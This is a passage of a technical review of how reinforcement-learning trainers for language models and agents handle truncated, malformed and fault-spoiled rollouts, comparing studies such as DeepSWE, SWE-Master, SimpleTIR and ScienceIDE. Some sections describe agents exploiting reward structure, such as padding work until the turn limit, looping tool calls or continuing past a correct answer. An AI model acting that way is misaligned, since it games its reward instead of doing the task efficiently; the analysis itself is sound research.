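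The effect on length also changed with the cap. At 20,000 tokens, masked models wrote longer answers than unmasked models, as expected when truncation carries no direct penalty. At 8,000 tokens, masked models wrote shorter answers, whereas in He and colleagues' experiment masking slowed the decline in length. The answers may have been shorter because, among those that finish, shorter ones are more often correct. The update would then favour brevity even without the truncated answers. The toy model cannot show this because it treats all finished answers as equally long.

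*Tricks or Traps* also measured the share of truncated answers that were stuck in a loop. In models already trained to follow instructions, this share grew during training without the mask, but fell and stayed low with it. This is surprising at first, because masking removes the penalty that a loop would otherwise receive.

One of the paper's examples suggests an explanation. Weaker models sometimes state the correct answer, keep writing until they reach the token limit, and still get full marks from the grader. Without a mask, the update reinforces the whole response, including the failure to stop. Masking removes that reward along with the penalties.

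However, this measurement gives loops as a share of truncated answers, so it would also fall if the masked model reached the token limit more often while reasoning normally. That could account for part of the difference at 20,000 tokens, where masked models wrote more. Counting loops as a share of all answers would show whether masking reduces looping.

### Masking only some truncated answers

If truncated answers are a mixture, a trainer can try to mask only the promising ones. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, did this for programming problems. Their conditional mask sets an answer's advantage to zero only if all of the following hold:

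- the answer reached the cap;
- it is either correct or incomplete, and not a complete wrong solution;
- its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, as a check for loops;
- a random draw selects it, with probability $\rho$.

All other truncated answers keep their ordinary advantages. The mask comes after the baseline.

The more answers the trainer masked, the faster answer length grew and the closer it came to the token limit. Masking 30% of the qualifying answers made length grow about as fast as masking every truncated answer. Heavier masking also made the model's answers less varied. Accuracy rose quickly under masking, then declined and levelled off. With more masking, accuracy peaked earlier but at a lower value. It declined rapidly under complete masking. The conditional mask gave the best final accuracy, ahead of both complete masking and no masking.

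Li and colleagues show these comparisons only as training curves and give scores only for their full method. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with a cap of 4,000 tokens and tested with 8,000 reached 38.7% on LiveCodeBench v6 with the full method and 36.3% with a simplified version of DAPO. The full method also changes the sampling temperature, so the mask's share of that gain is unknown. The loop check's contribution is also unclear. Two adjacent blocks of 128 tokens match exactly only if the length of the repeated passage divides 128, so the check would detect a 64-token loop but miss a 50-token one.

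In the same experiments, starting with a small cap reduced both the length and the variety of answers, and raising the cap later did not fully undo the effect. After enough training under the small cap, there was little recovery. In mathematics, He and colleagues saw no such lasting harm. Their model already wrote very long answers before training began, which may have made the habit easier to restore than in the models Li and colleagues used, which wrote shorter answers.

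### When most answers reach the cap

Masking can also leave too little data to learn from. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which normal reasoning often exceeded the token limit. Turning on the mask removed most of the batch, the remaining answers in each group seldom differed in reward, and learning stalled. The cause was not visible in the loss curve. Verma recommends raising the limit or turning off the mask when normal reasoning is often cut off. This is one practitioner's account without figures, but simple arithmetic shows how it could happen.

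If the trainer drops truncated answers from a group of 8 before computing the baseline, the group provides a signal only if at least one right and one wrong answer finished. If the trainer counts truncated answers as failures instead, the group provides a signal whenever 1 to 7 of its answers are right.

| Share of answers truncated | Groups with a signal, truncated answers dropped | Groups with a signal, truncated answers scored as failures |
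|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94% | 94% |
| 60% | 64% | 73% |
| 90% | 10% | 26% |

When 20% of answers are truncated, masking removes almost none of the groups that could provide a training signal. At 90%, few such groups remain, and masking removes more than half of them. Applying the mask after computing the baseline preserves some of these groups, because a single correct answer among seven truncated ones still gets a positive advantage.

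## Masking agents that run out of turns, context or time

An agent can run out of turns or time as well as tokens, whereas a model answering a maths question can run out only of tokens. A long test log fills the agent's context with text it did not write, and a slow test suite takes up time while the agent generates nothing. An agent that makes many small edits may reach the turn limit with most of its context still free.

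An agent can also run out of turns, context or time through its own mistakes. It may repeat the same search, keep testing a patch that already works, or never call the tool that submits its answer. A failing score is accurate in these cases, and masking the rollout removes the direct penalty for the behavior that caused the failure.

An agent stopped before it finishes may leave usable work, unlike a model that writes a single answer. A coding agent's edits are already in the repository, so the trainer can run the tests on them. A research agent that is still reading web pages usually has nothing to grade.

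### Compact filtering in DeepSWE

The best-known case for masking comes from Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), which describes a coding agent trained with the Agentica research team. The developers trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, using only reinforcement learning, with no demonstrations. The agent worked on 4,500 bug-fixing tasks from the R2E-Gym collection and received a reward of 1 if its patch passed the tests. The developers masked every rollout that reached the context limit, the turn limit or a 20-minute generation limit, which they call compact filtering.

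Together AI mainly wanted to avoid rewarding accidental success. An agent may fix a bug in its first ten turns without noticing, then edit unrelated files until it hits a limit. If the tests still pass, the update reinforces the aimless edits along with the fix, and training can collapse as such habits build up. The mask limits reinforcement to rollouts that end in a deliberate submission, which encourages the agent to test its work before submitting. *DAPO*, by contrast, masked truncated answers because their failing scores might be undeserved.

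The other reason is that the mask is supposed to make the agent think less at each turn and take more turns. In one masked run, average response length fell while the number of turns rose, but a masked run alone cannot show that the mask caused the change.

On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, the agent's score rose from 23% to 42.2% in 200 training steps. This gain reflects the whole training algorithm, and Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview* model card lists compact filtering as one of its seven design choices, alongside looser clipping and the removal of the KL penalty. The direct evidence for the mask is a separate comparison on a 14-billion-parameter model, in which it prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. Together AI presents that comparison as training curves, which support the claim that the mask stabilizes training but don't show how much it adds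 to the final score.

Raising the trained agent's context limit from 32,000 tokens to as many as 128,000 added at most 2 points, so few of the rollouts that ran out of context at 32,000 tokens can have been close to success. This weakens *DAPO*'s argument for masking in this case but does not affect the argument about accidental success.

### The same mask in SWE-Master

Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, tried the same kind of mask on another coding agent, and the agent's reward declined until training collapsed. Before reinforcement learning, they had trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on about 60,000 examples from two stronger models' successful rollouts, which brought it to 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified. During reinforcement learning, each rollout could use up to 150 turns, 108,000 tokens of context and 5,400 seconds.

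Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts ran out of budget, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests without submitting anything. Song and colleagues graded the unsubmitted patches and found that 24.3% resolved the issue, so about 5% of all rollouts contained a working repair. They attribute the failure to submit mainly to a lack of confidence, which kept the agent checking its work, and to tests that were stricter than the task required.

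Giving these rollouts a reward of 0 did not work either. The average reward fell and training eventually collapsed, so the experiment does not show that masking is worse than an ordinary failing score.

Grading the unfinished work was the treatment that worked. When a rollout hits a limit, the trainer submits the repository as it stands and runs the tests. A working patch gets a reward of 0.5, half the reward for a working patch the agent submits itself, and a failing patch gets 0. After every turn, the environment also shows the agent how many turns remain.

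To see how the treatments differ, suppose that in a group of four rollouts, the size used in this training, the agent submits one working patch and one failing patch. It hits a limit in the other two, with a working patch in only one of them. Song and colleagues compare each reward with the mean of the other three and do not divide by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the truncated rollouts | Submitted, works | Submitted, fails | Truncated, works | Truncated, fails |
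|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 1.00 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Reward of 0, then masked | 1.00 | −0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Graded, with half reward | 0.83 | −0.50 | 0.17 | −0.50 |

Only grading separates the working patch from the failing one. It also provides a signal on hard tasks where the agent's only success came in a truncated rollout. The four rewards are then 0.5, 0, 0 and 0, whereas under the other two treatments they are all 0, so the group has zero variance. On an easy task where the other three rollouts submit working patches, the truncated rollout gets an advantage of −0.5 even though its patch works, so the update discourages unnecessary checking.

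Unlike the masked run, the stable run therefore rewarded rollouts that ran out of turns, context or time if their patches worked, and penalised them if they failed. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences prevented the collapse. But training remained stable even though the trainer rewarded patches the agent had not chosen to submit, which suggests that accidental success is less dangerous than Together AI feared, at least for this agent.

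Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score from 57.8% to 61.4%, but it also made the rollouts longer. In evaluation, with a limit of 150 turns, the average rose from about 94 turns to 111. The most common lengths after training were between 120 and 140 turns, whereas the agent had previously tended to submit earlier. Song and colleagues interpret the longer rollouts as more active debugging, since the agent ran more commands and made more edits. Its success rate rose with the turn limit, levelling off beyond about 125 turns.

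The reward may have contributed to this shift. A working patch earns 1 whether the agent submits it at turn 30 or turn 149, and 0.5 if the agent reaches the turn limit before submitting it. An agent that can see how many turns remain therefore benefits from checking its work until shortly before the limit. Some of the checking was probably unnecessary, because after further training on demonstrations with a better tool for navigating code, the average fell to 92 turns while the score stayed at 61.0%. The new tool may explain part of the reduction, though.

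### When a penalty makes each turn shorter

*ScienceIDE* makes the most direct comparison of masked and unmasked training for an agent. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to repair defects in scientific software, with limits of 50 turns and 65,536 response tokens. It masks only rollouts that reach either limit, not those that time out because of the infrastructure. The masked rollouts' rewards still count towards the group's baseline.

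| | Mean reward during training | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0.339, rising to 0.573, then falling to 0.078 | from 1,125 to 327 |
| Masked | from 0.487 to 0.914 | from 1,095 to 1,165 |

*ScienceIDE* attributes the collapse to an interaction between the two limits. The loss averages over tokens, so a truncated rollout of 60,000 tokens has four times the weight of a 15,000-token rollout with the same advantage. The penalty for hitting a limit therefore falls most heavily on the longest rollouts, and the model learned to write less at each turn. With shorter turns, more rollouts reached the 50-turn limit and were penalized. This cycle cannot occur when a model writes a single answer, because the only limit is on length and writing less always keeps the model further from it.

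Stale data is unlikely to explain the collapse. The trainer generated rollouts with a slightly older copy of the model, but measures of mismatch between the two copies stayed normal while the reward fell.

The mask did not make the agent run out of turns, context or time more often. The table compares the last five training steps with the first five in masked runs on two codebases.

| Codebase | Truncated rollouts | Mean reward of finished rollouts |
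|---|---|---|
| LAPS, a plasma simulator | 39.5% → 6.6% | 0.683 → 0.883 |
| MITgcm-biogeo, an ocean model | 34.1% → 23.8% | 0.571 → 0.747 |

In Skywork's single-answer experiment, dropping truncated answers raised accuracy among finished answers but also raised the rate of truncation. Here the agent finished more often and did better when it finished. On held-out repairs, its mean reward rose from 0.357 to 0.857 for LAPS and from 0.286 to 0.571 for MITgcm-biogeo.

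The comparison includes only one unmasked run, and *ScienceIDE* did not measure how much results vary between repeated runs. The rewards already differed at the first recorded step, 0.339 against 0.487, but each step used only 16 tasks, so the gap could be due to chance. The instructions also named the file, the line and the type of edit required, so the agent was more likely to succeed from the start than one that had to find the defect itself.

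About 40% of rollouts in the LAPS run were truncated at first, but most of the batch remained after masking, unlike in the stalled run Verma describes in *What Broke & Why*. A trainer could detect such excessive masking early by logging the share of rollouts each limit removes.

### Research agents that never answer

Research agents that run out of turns, context or time usually leave nothing to grade, so the choice is mainly between masking the rollout and penalising it. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages, with a limit of 8 turns and about 16,000 tokens. Between 10% and 15% of rollouts ended without an answer. The trainer gave these rollouts a reward of −0.2, included that reward in the baseline and masked their tokens.

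Removing the mask, so that unfinished rollouts counted as negative examples, lowered all four scores of the 8-billion-parameter agent. Zeng and colleagues also tested a limit of 6 turns, which gives a comparison for the size of the drop.

| | Multi-step questions | GPQA | WebWalkerQA | GAIA, four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, 8 turns | 0.650 | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.510 |
| Unmasked, 8 turns | 0.631 | 0.457 | 0.432 | 0.497 |
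| Masked, 6 turns | 0.624 | 0.438 | 0.456 | 0.502 |

Removing the mask reduced performance about as much as taking away two of the eight turns. The smaller differences could be noise, but they all go in the same direction.

In this trainer, rollouts that run out still affect training despite the mask, because their reward of −0.2 lowers the baseline. A wrong answer in the correct format earns 0. Suppose 14 of a group's 16 rollouts give such an answer and the other 2 run out. The mean reward is −0.025, and after GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each wrong answer has an advantage of +0.38. If running out also earned 0, the group would have zero variance and no answer would be reinforced. Reinforcing the 14 wrong answers is a drawback because Zeng and colleagues found that the agents were already prone to answering before they had searched enough.

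Alibaba's *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) also excludes some failed rollouts from the loss, such as those that exceed the length limit without giving an answer. In early experiments, including all failed rollouts made training much less stable and could cause it to collapse over long runs. The report presents the exclusion as a practical measure for stability and does not give scores for a run without it.

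Another experiment in the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* suggests that training can still favour shorter rollouts when such a mask is used. It compared agents trained with context limits of 32,000, 48,000 and 64,000 tokens, on tasks chosen to be moderately difficult for the agent with the largest limit. Responses grew longer at 64,000 tokens, stayed level at 48,000 and became shorter at 32,000. The report attributes the shortening to tasks that need more than 32,000 tokens, on which the agent with the smallest limit would usually earn a reward of 0.

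If the developers also excluded unfinished rollouts from the loss in these runs, their zero rewards could still have favoured brief work by lowering the baseline on tasks where some rollouts succeeded within the limit.

### Separating loops from slow work

Huawei Cloud's *AgentOmnia* (2026) warns that masking truncated rollouts may favour longer responses. Instead of masking them all, its trainer checks each one for problems such as redundant or repeated tool calls, gives a negative reward to those with problems, and discards the rest. The developers had noticed that in failed rollouts the agent often repeated tool calls until the context ran out, instead of asking the user for missing information.

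This rule penalises an obvious loop without penalising a long attempt that was making progress. It resembles the check for repeated text that Li and colleagues added to their mask for programming answers. The behaviour in *SWE-Master* would be harder to catch, because an agent that keeps writing new tests never makes exactly the same call twice. The rule is one part of a much larger method, so *AgentOmnia*'s benchmark scores don't isolate the rule's effect.

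### Why the coding results conflict

Song and colleagues attribute their disagreement with *DeepSWE* to differences in the starting model and the tasks. DeepSWE learned without demonstrations on the relatively simple R2E-Gym tasks, while their agent had already learned from long demonstrations on a more varied collection of tasks. The other two experiments that compared masking with an alternative help test this explanation.

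| Source | Starting model | Truncated early in training | Alternative to the mask | Result with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together AI | 14 billion parameters | not reported | no mask | collapse prevented or delayed |
| Song and colleagues | 32 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations | about 20% | half reward for working patches | collapse |
| *ScienceIDE* | 4 billion parameters, no demonstrations | 34% to 40% in masked runs | ordinary reward, usually 0 | collapse avoided |
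| Zeng and colleagues | 8 billion parameters, trained on demonstrations | 10% to 15% | reward of −0.2 | higher scores |

The share of truncated rollouts does not explain the conflict, since the mask helped at both lower and higher rates than the 20% at which it failed. Prior training on demonstrations does not explain it alone, because Zeng and colleagues' agents had that training and still benefited from the mask, but it may matter in combination with long coding tasks. Together AI also tried reinforcement learning on four models trained on demonstrations from Claude, and none improved after 100 iterations. This result fits Song and colleagues' explanation, but the attempts could have failed for many reasons unrelated to the mask.

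The success rate among finished rollouts is another possible explanation. In the toy model of the previous section, masking encourages truncation only when finished attempts mostly fail. Finished rollouts in *ScienceIDE* had mean rewards of 0.57 and 0.68 early in training, and truncation fell. *SWE-Master*'s training reward started at 0.35 with 20% of rollouts truncated, which implies that only about 40% of submitted patches worked. The same reasoning would predict more truncation in DeepSWE, which began at 23% on SWE-bench Verified, although its success rate on its own training tasks may have been higher.

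The more likely explanation seems to be what the agent was doing when it ran out of turns, context or time. In *SWE-Master*, the agent often had a working patch but kept testing instead of submitting it. Masking such a rollout neither rewards the patch nor directly penalizes the extra testing. In *ScienceIDE*, many of the longest rollouts were attempts at the hardest repairs, and the agent finished more of them as it improved. The evidence is incomplete, because only Song and colleagues report how many truncated rollouts contained a correct solution.

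The experiments also compared masking with different alternatives. *ScienceIDE* and Zeng and colleagues found it better than treating every truncated rollout as a failure. Song and colleagues found it worse than grading the unfinished work, which the other two did not test. For coding agents, whose patches can be tested at any point, grading unfinished work currently has the stronger support. A training run that rewarded working patches but masked rollouts with failing ones would show whether penalizing the failures is also necessary.

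## Removing malformed and empty turns

The software that runs an agent's actions has nothing to run if the agent leaves a code block unfinished, writes a tool call that does not parse, or stops partway through its reasoning. Several trainers remove rollouts that contain such turns, even when the agent had plenty of turns and context left.

The main case for removing malformed and empty turns comes from mathematics with a Python interpreter. *SimpleTIR* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, to reason, write code and read the result over several turns, with a limit of five at first and ten later. Without a filter, the gradient spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed, although training went smoothly when the model had only one turn.

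### How tool output leads to very large gradients

Xue and colleagues trace the instability to the text the interpreter returns, which can look very different from what the model learned to write. The trainer masks that text, so the model doesn't learn to produce it, but it stays in the context and affects the next turn. The model's predictions become less certain, and it samples improbable tokens more often. Those tokens also join the context, which moves the following turn still further from what the model learned to write. In one rollout they plot token by token, the first turn consists of probable tokens, improbable stretches appear in the second and third turns, and the fourth is nonsense.

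Improbable tokens can produce very large gradients. For a token $c$ that the model wrote, the gradient with respect to the logits (the scores the model turns into probabilities) has size

$$\lVert\nabla_z J\rVert=\frac{\rho\,|A|}{N}\sqrt{1-2P(c)+\sum_j P(j)^2},$$

unless clipping sets it to zero. Here $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote in the rollout, $A$ is the advantage, and $P(j)$ is the current probability of token $j$. The ratio $\rho$ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the model generated it. It moves away from 1 because the trainer makes several updates on each batch.

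Clipping limits the ratio $\rho$ to 1.28 when the advantage is positive, but sets no upper limit when it is negative. A token generated with probability 0.0001 has a ratio of 10 if its probability rises to 0.001, while one generated with probability 0.5 can never have a ratio above 2. The spikes therefore come mainly from improbable tokens in rollouts that scored below average.

The square root cannot exceed about 1.4, so it doesn't cause spikes by itself, but it keeps the gradient large on improbable tokens. If the remaining probability is all on one other token, the square root is about 100 times larger for a token with probability near zero than for one with probability 0.99.

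The training settings also scale down the whole gradient whenever its norm exceeds 1. If the unfiltered run used the same settings, this scaling prevented a spike from causing one enormous step. The spike more likely did harm by dominating the direction of the update, because scaling it down also shrinks the contribution of every other rollout in the batch.

Xue and colleagues also describe a credit assignment problem. If the model reasons well for two turns but fails in the fourth, every turn in the rollout gets the same negative advantage, including the good ones. Because these failures tend to come late, training makes the model less likely to use several turns, and it ends up answering in one.

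### The void-turn filter and its ablation

A void turn contains neither a complete code block nor a final answer. Typical examples are half-written code, repeated text, and a response that ends early because the model sampled the stop token by chance. Void turns are rare in successful rollouts and common in those that break down, so the trainer can treat them as a sign of improbable text without setting a threshold. If any turn in a rollout is void, the trainer masks the entire rollout.

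Xue and colleagues write both that they mask the loss of a rollout with a void turn and that they remove the rollout from the batch before the update, so it is unclear whether the rollout still counts toward the baseline. If it does, some indirect pressure against void turns would remain, as with truncated rollouts.

The table compares the filter with four alternatives by accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. Because the other runs were unstable, their figures are the best scores reached within 1,000 updates.

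| Training method | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Mask rollouts with a void turn | 50.5 | 88.4 |
| No filter | 20.8 | 73.1 |
| Mask the least probable tokens | 23.3 | 72.8 |
| Mask the tokens with the highest ratio $\rho$ | 26.3 | 75.0 |
| Stop at a void turn, but train on the rollout | 26.1 | 77.3 |

A model trained without tools scored 22.1% on AIME 2024, so the interpreter clearly helped only when training used the void-turn filter. In the last row, ending the rollout at the void turn prevents the nonsense that would follow, but recovers only about 5 of the 30 points. Most of the benefit apparently comes from not training on these rollouts as failures, which fits the explanation about credit.

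The two token masks target the suspected cause directly but had little effect. Xue and colleagues say the masks' thresholds are hard to tune and the masks leave the credit problem in place. Masking single tokens also discards much less data than masking whole rollouts, so the comparison varies both the amount of data discarded and the criterion for discarding it. A run that masked the same number of failed rollouts as the rollout mask, but chose them at random, would have separated the two effects.

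The filtered model's final training phase allowed ten turns and longer responses, and the other runs may not have had that phase. This difference is unlikely to explain the gap on AIME 2024, where raising the turn limit brought no clear benefit.

A later comparison in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* supports the main result. Cao, Yan and colleagues (2026) retrained the same base model on a different set of problems, with and without the void-turn filter. The filter raised accuracy from 10.6% to 33.3% on AIME 2024 and from 42.1% to 77.5% on MATH500. Both AIME scores are far below the original ones, but the gap between them is again more than 20 points.

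### Reasoning patterns after training

Xue and colleagues also looked at how a 32-billion-parameter version solved problems. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet label correct solutions from their model and from ReTool, a model that learned from demonstrations before reinforcement learning.

| Pattern in correct solutions | ReTool | Void-turn filter, no demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Solving sub-questions in successive code blocks | 18.9% | 46.5% |
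| Checking a result in another way | 82.4% | 86.0% |
| Rewriting code that had an error | 25.8% | 38.0% |

SimpleTIR attributes its model's more varied reasoning to training without demonstrations, not to the filter. The filter helped indirectly by making that training stable enough to finish. ReTool's reasoning was less varied, but it scored higher on AIME 2024, with 67.0% against 59.9%. The two models also differ in their starting point and training data.

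### Recoveries that the filter discards

The model can have a high rate of error correction even though its trainer discards rollouts with void turns, because a void turn is a narrower category than a mistake. Code that crashes is still a complete code block, so the trainer keeps a rollout in which the model reads the error message and repairs its program. It discards a rollout in which the model leaves a code block unclosed, even if the model then recovers and solves the problem.

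The model therefore gets no credit for recovering from a void turn. This matters little if such recoveries are as rare as Xue and colleagues suggest, though they give no count. It would matter most in deployment, where an agent that produces a void turn has to continue from a situation it was not trained on.

Masking a whole rollout for one void turn also removes a larger share of rollouts as they get longer. Suppose each turn has a 2% chance of being void, independently of the others. The trainer would mask 10% of 5-turn rollouts, 33% of 20-turn rollouts and 64% of 50-turn rollouts. On a task that the agent can solve in either 5 turns or 20, short solutions would be over-represented among the remaining rollouts. This bias is modest with a limit of ten turns, but it would be larger for the coding agents in the previous section, which work for 50 to 150 turns. Xue and colleagues caution that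 void turns may not be a suitable indicator for other kinds of task.

A trainer could keep every successful recovery by masking only failed rollouts that contain a void turn. Unless the trainer masked the void turns in successful rollouts separately, this would also reinforce them, because all tokens in a rollout share one advantage. None of the experiments described here tested either variant.

### Whether the agent stops producing void turns

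Xue and colleagues do not report how the share of void turns changed during training. But they print a rollout in which their 7-billion-parameter model, working on an AIME problem, produces a void turn and then garbled text, so the failure still occurred at some stage of training despite the filter.

Cao and colleagues measured related behaviour in their three trained models. The last two columns are averages over seven mathematics benchmarks.

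| Training method | Tool calls with valid code | Tool calls per response | Responses in the required answer format |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 54% | 0.5 | 37% |
| Void-turn filter | 99% | 1.7 | 65% |
| TAO-RL, their own method | 99% | 2.0 | 72% |

The unfiltered model made about one tool call for every two responses, as one would expect if penalties for failures in later turns had made it return to answering in a single turn. The filtered model used the interpreter more often, and its code almost always ran.

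Valid code does not rule out void turns, however, because an unfinished code block may never reach the interpreter and so would not count as a tool call. The answer format is a better indicator of whether rollouts end properly. The filtered model did less well on this measure, following the format in 88% of responses on MATH500 but in only 43% to 52% on the hardest competitions. Some of the responses that didn't follow it may have run out of tokens or turns without containing a void turn, so these figures don't establish how often void turns occurred.

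Even a clear fall in void turns could have two causes. Counting the masked rollouts in the baseline could have trained the model to avoid void turns, or the model could have avoided the collapse that makes them more common. Plotting the void-turn rate from the first step would help to distinguish these causes, because the rate should fall below its starting value if the model is learning to avoid void turns.

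### Malformed tool calls

A turn can contain a tool call and still be unusable if the call is malformed. The web-research agents trained by Zeng and colleagues have to write each call in a fixed JSON format, and even a missing comma makes it unreadable. Their first trainer returned the parser's error message to the model as if it were a tool's reply and let the rollout continue. This worked reasonably well for the 8-billion-parameter agent, but the 4-billion-parameter agent collapsed after about 40 steps and produced so many malformed calls that training crashed.

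In the revised version, the trainer ends a rollout at the first malformed call and gives it a reward of −0.2, the same reward it gives rollouts that run out of turns or tokens. It masks only the rollouts that run out, which Zeng and colleagues also call "void", so the penalty directly discourages malformed calls but not unfinished searches.

Ending the rollout and training on it as a failure is close to the treatment that did poorly in the mathematics experiment. The starting models may explain the different results. The research agents had already learned the format from demonstrations, so malformed calls were presumably uncommon at first and a penalty could keep them uncommon. The mathematics model had no such training, and its void turns came after long stretches of improbable text, where a negative advantage does the most damage. A malformed call is also a local error that the trainer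 can catch before the text deteriorates.

Because this fix ends rollouts at the first parsing error, the agent never practises reading the error and correcting the call. The larger agent coped with the original design, so the stricter rule may deprive it of a useful skill for little gain in stability.

Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *AgentCPM-Explore*, masked format errors when training a research agent of the same small size. They argue that wrong penalties easily disrupt a small model's training, and that discarding a rollout is safer than trying to work out which step to penalize. Their trainer has three filters. One removes failures caused by the environment, such as server errors. Another masks format failures, including unreadable JSON, a report in place of a short answer, and text that repeats until it hits the length limit. The last removes successes with very few turns and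 failures with very many.

When they switched off either the format filter or the filter on extreme lengths, performance declined during training and the variety of the model's output collapsed. They think the model had learned to avoid useful exploration because it was penalized for small mistakes in otherwise sound work. They report only one learning curve per setting, without scores. The results also can't distinguish the effect of short successes from that of long failures, since the trainer removed both together.

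Besides removing noise, the length filter favours longer work, because the trainer reinforces only the longer successes and discourages only the shorter failures. This may suit a research agent that tends to answer too early, but it could teach a coding agent to keep working after it has finished the task.

Masking format errors also means treating them as unrelated to the model's ability. This is reasonable if the model already knows the format and slips occasionally, but less so for endless repetition, which *AgentOmnia* penalises when the model repeats tool calls.

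### Rollouts that never submit an answer

An agent may also do valid work but never submit it. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang et al., 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to analyse data in Python and record the evidence for each conclusion. The agent finishes by calling a submission function in its code. The trainer masks a rollout if the agent does not submit within 50 turns, or if none of its tool calls succeeds. A turn without code ends the rollout immediately, so a rollout with an empty turn is usually masked too. The mask also covers the KL penalty, so these rollouts do not pull the agent towards the reference model.

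Jin and colleagues say the mask is meant to keep the model from imitating its own malformed rollouts early in training. But a rollout without a submission gets no reward for its code or answer and incurs a further penalty, so it would normally have a negative advantage. The mask therefore mostly removes updates that would push the model away from such rollouts.

If the baseline includes the masked rollouts, they lower it, so training still encourages the agent somewhat to submit. This can also reinforce wrong answers, as with the research agents that ran out of turns.

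The published comparisons do not test this mask. The reinforcement learning stage raised the agent's overall score from 70.4 to 73.7, but the mask is one of many parts of that stage.

### Filters meant to encourage tool use

Cao and colleagues' method, TAO-RL, discards zero-variance groups, as well as any rollout with a wrong answer and no successful tool call. The second rule keeps a correct rollout even if all its code crashed. Unlike the void-turn filter, it also keeps rollouts in which the agent makes an error but recovers successfully.

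On the 7-billion-parameter model, TAO-RL scored higher than the void-turn filter on all seven benchmarks, by 0.3 to 4.0 points on each and 2.0 on average. TAO-RL also strengthens the update on uncertain tokens that follow a tool's reply, so the gain cannot be attributed to its filtering alone. On AIME 2025, TAO-RL beat a variant that kept zero-variance groups and ordered tasks from easy to hard, and TAO-RL's gradient fluctuated less.

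Cao and colleagues describe the rule as a way to remove rollouts whose tool calls all failed. Their formula counts successful calls, however, so it also removes rollouts that answered wrongly without calling a tool. Such filters can have the opposite of their intended effect. Suppose 8 of the 16 rollouts in a group use no tool and 2 of them are correct, while the other 8 use a tool and 4 of them are correct. The table shows the total advantage for each kind of rollout, not divided by the standard deviation.

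| Treatment | No tool | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all rollouts | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Drop wrong no-tool rollouts before the baseline | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| Mask wrong no-tool rollouts after the baseline | +1.25 | +1.00 |
| Drop all no-tool rollouts before the baseline | absent | 0 |
| Mask all no-tool rollouts after the baseline | 0 | +1.00 |

Tools help on this task, and ordinary training favours them. Dropping only the wrong no-tool rollouts reverses that preference, because working without a tool then seems to succeed every time. The same bias arises if only the wrong rollouts are dropped among those whose code crashed, because lucky guesses are still rewarded while unlucky ones are not penalised.

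Dropping every rollout without a tool call avoids the reversal, but by itself it does not teach the agent to use tools, because the trainer can no longer compare rollouts that use the tool with rollouts that do not. This can protect tool use early in training, when an unskilled agent does better without the tool and ordinary training would teach it to stop using the tool. It also prevents the agent from learning which tasks need no tool. Masking after the baseline is the only filter in the table that favours tool use over working without a tool, and it does so less strongly than training with no filter.

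The reversal did not appear in TAO-RL's results. Its agent called tools slightly more often than the agent trained with the void-turn filter. Wrong answers without a successful call may have been too few to matter, or the rest of the method may have outweighed their effect.

### Errors that never reach the trainer

The software around an agent can also remove malformed calls before any filter applies. If it prompts the model again whenever a call does not parse, and keeps only the attempt that works, the rollout that reaches the trainer contains no malformed calls. The discarded attempt receives no reward and is not included in the group, so the update does not directly penalize the error.

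The agent then depends on the software that corrects it. Suppose one attempt in ten is malformed and the software allows three independent attempts per call. Only one call in a thousand fails all three, and 98% of rollouts with 20 calls contain no failed call. Without retries, the same agent would complete 20 calls without an error only 12% of the time. Training can leave the rate of malformed attempts unchanged or even let it rise, and the reward will barely change as long as the retries succeed. Counting the discarded attempts in each rollout would show any change in this rate, and the trainer could also apply a small penalty based on the count.

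## Excluding rollouts spoiled by crashes and faulty environments

Software that silently retries malformed calls hides the agent's mistakes from the trainer. Infrastructure failures can instead make a rollout fail when the agent made no mistake. If a connection drops, a machine runs out of disk space or the grader reads the wrong settings, the rollout ends with an undeserved reward of 0 or no reward at all. Many trainers exclude these rollouts, but an agent that can run any command can also crash its own sandbox, so a crash may be the agent's fault.

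### How much damage faults do

The KwaiKAT Team's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding agent whose predecessor often crashed in training or improved very slowly. The developers first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. They then audited a sample of early rollouts and found at least one sandbox fault in about 16% of them. Full disks caused timeouts that spoiled 6% to 7% of all rollouts. Bugs in the framework, such as wrong system settings, corrupted the grading of 6% to 7% of samples, in effect flipping the reward. In the worst cases, a single fault left the agent with empty observations for about 40 steps.

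Repairs brought the error rate below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes to the training may have contributed. The developers also fixed the faults instead of just excluding the affected rollouts. Exclusion could not have dealt with the flipped rewards, because nobody can tell a wrong verdict from a correct one until someone finds the bug.

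Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar change in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter agent on AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps that the agent operates by writing code. Early runs, in which faults silently corrupted the environment, levelled off at about 47% of tasks completed. After they stabilised the servers and began excluding spoiled rollouts, comparable training recipes reached 73% to 74%. They cannot tell how much of the gain came from removing false failures and how much from losing fewer rollouts.

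*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately injected faults. A fault probability of only 0.5% affected about 9% of rollouts, because each rollout has many steps, and it visibly changed the validation curves. A fault can spoil a rollout without ending it. In one case, the agent mistook an injected out-of-memory error for part of the task, changed its plan and missed the real bug.

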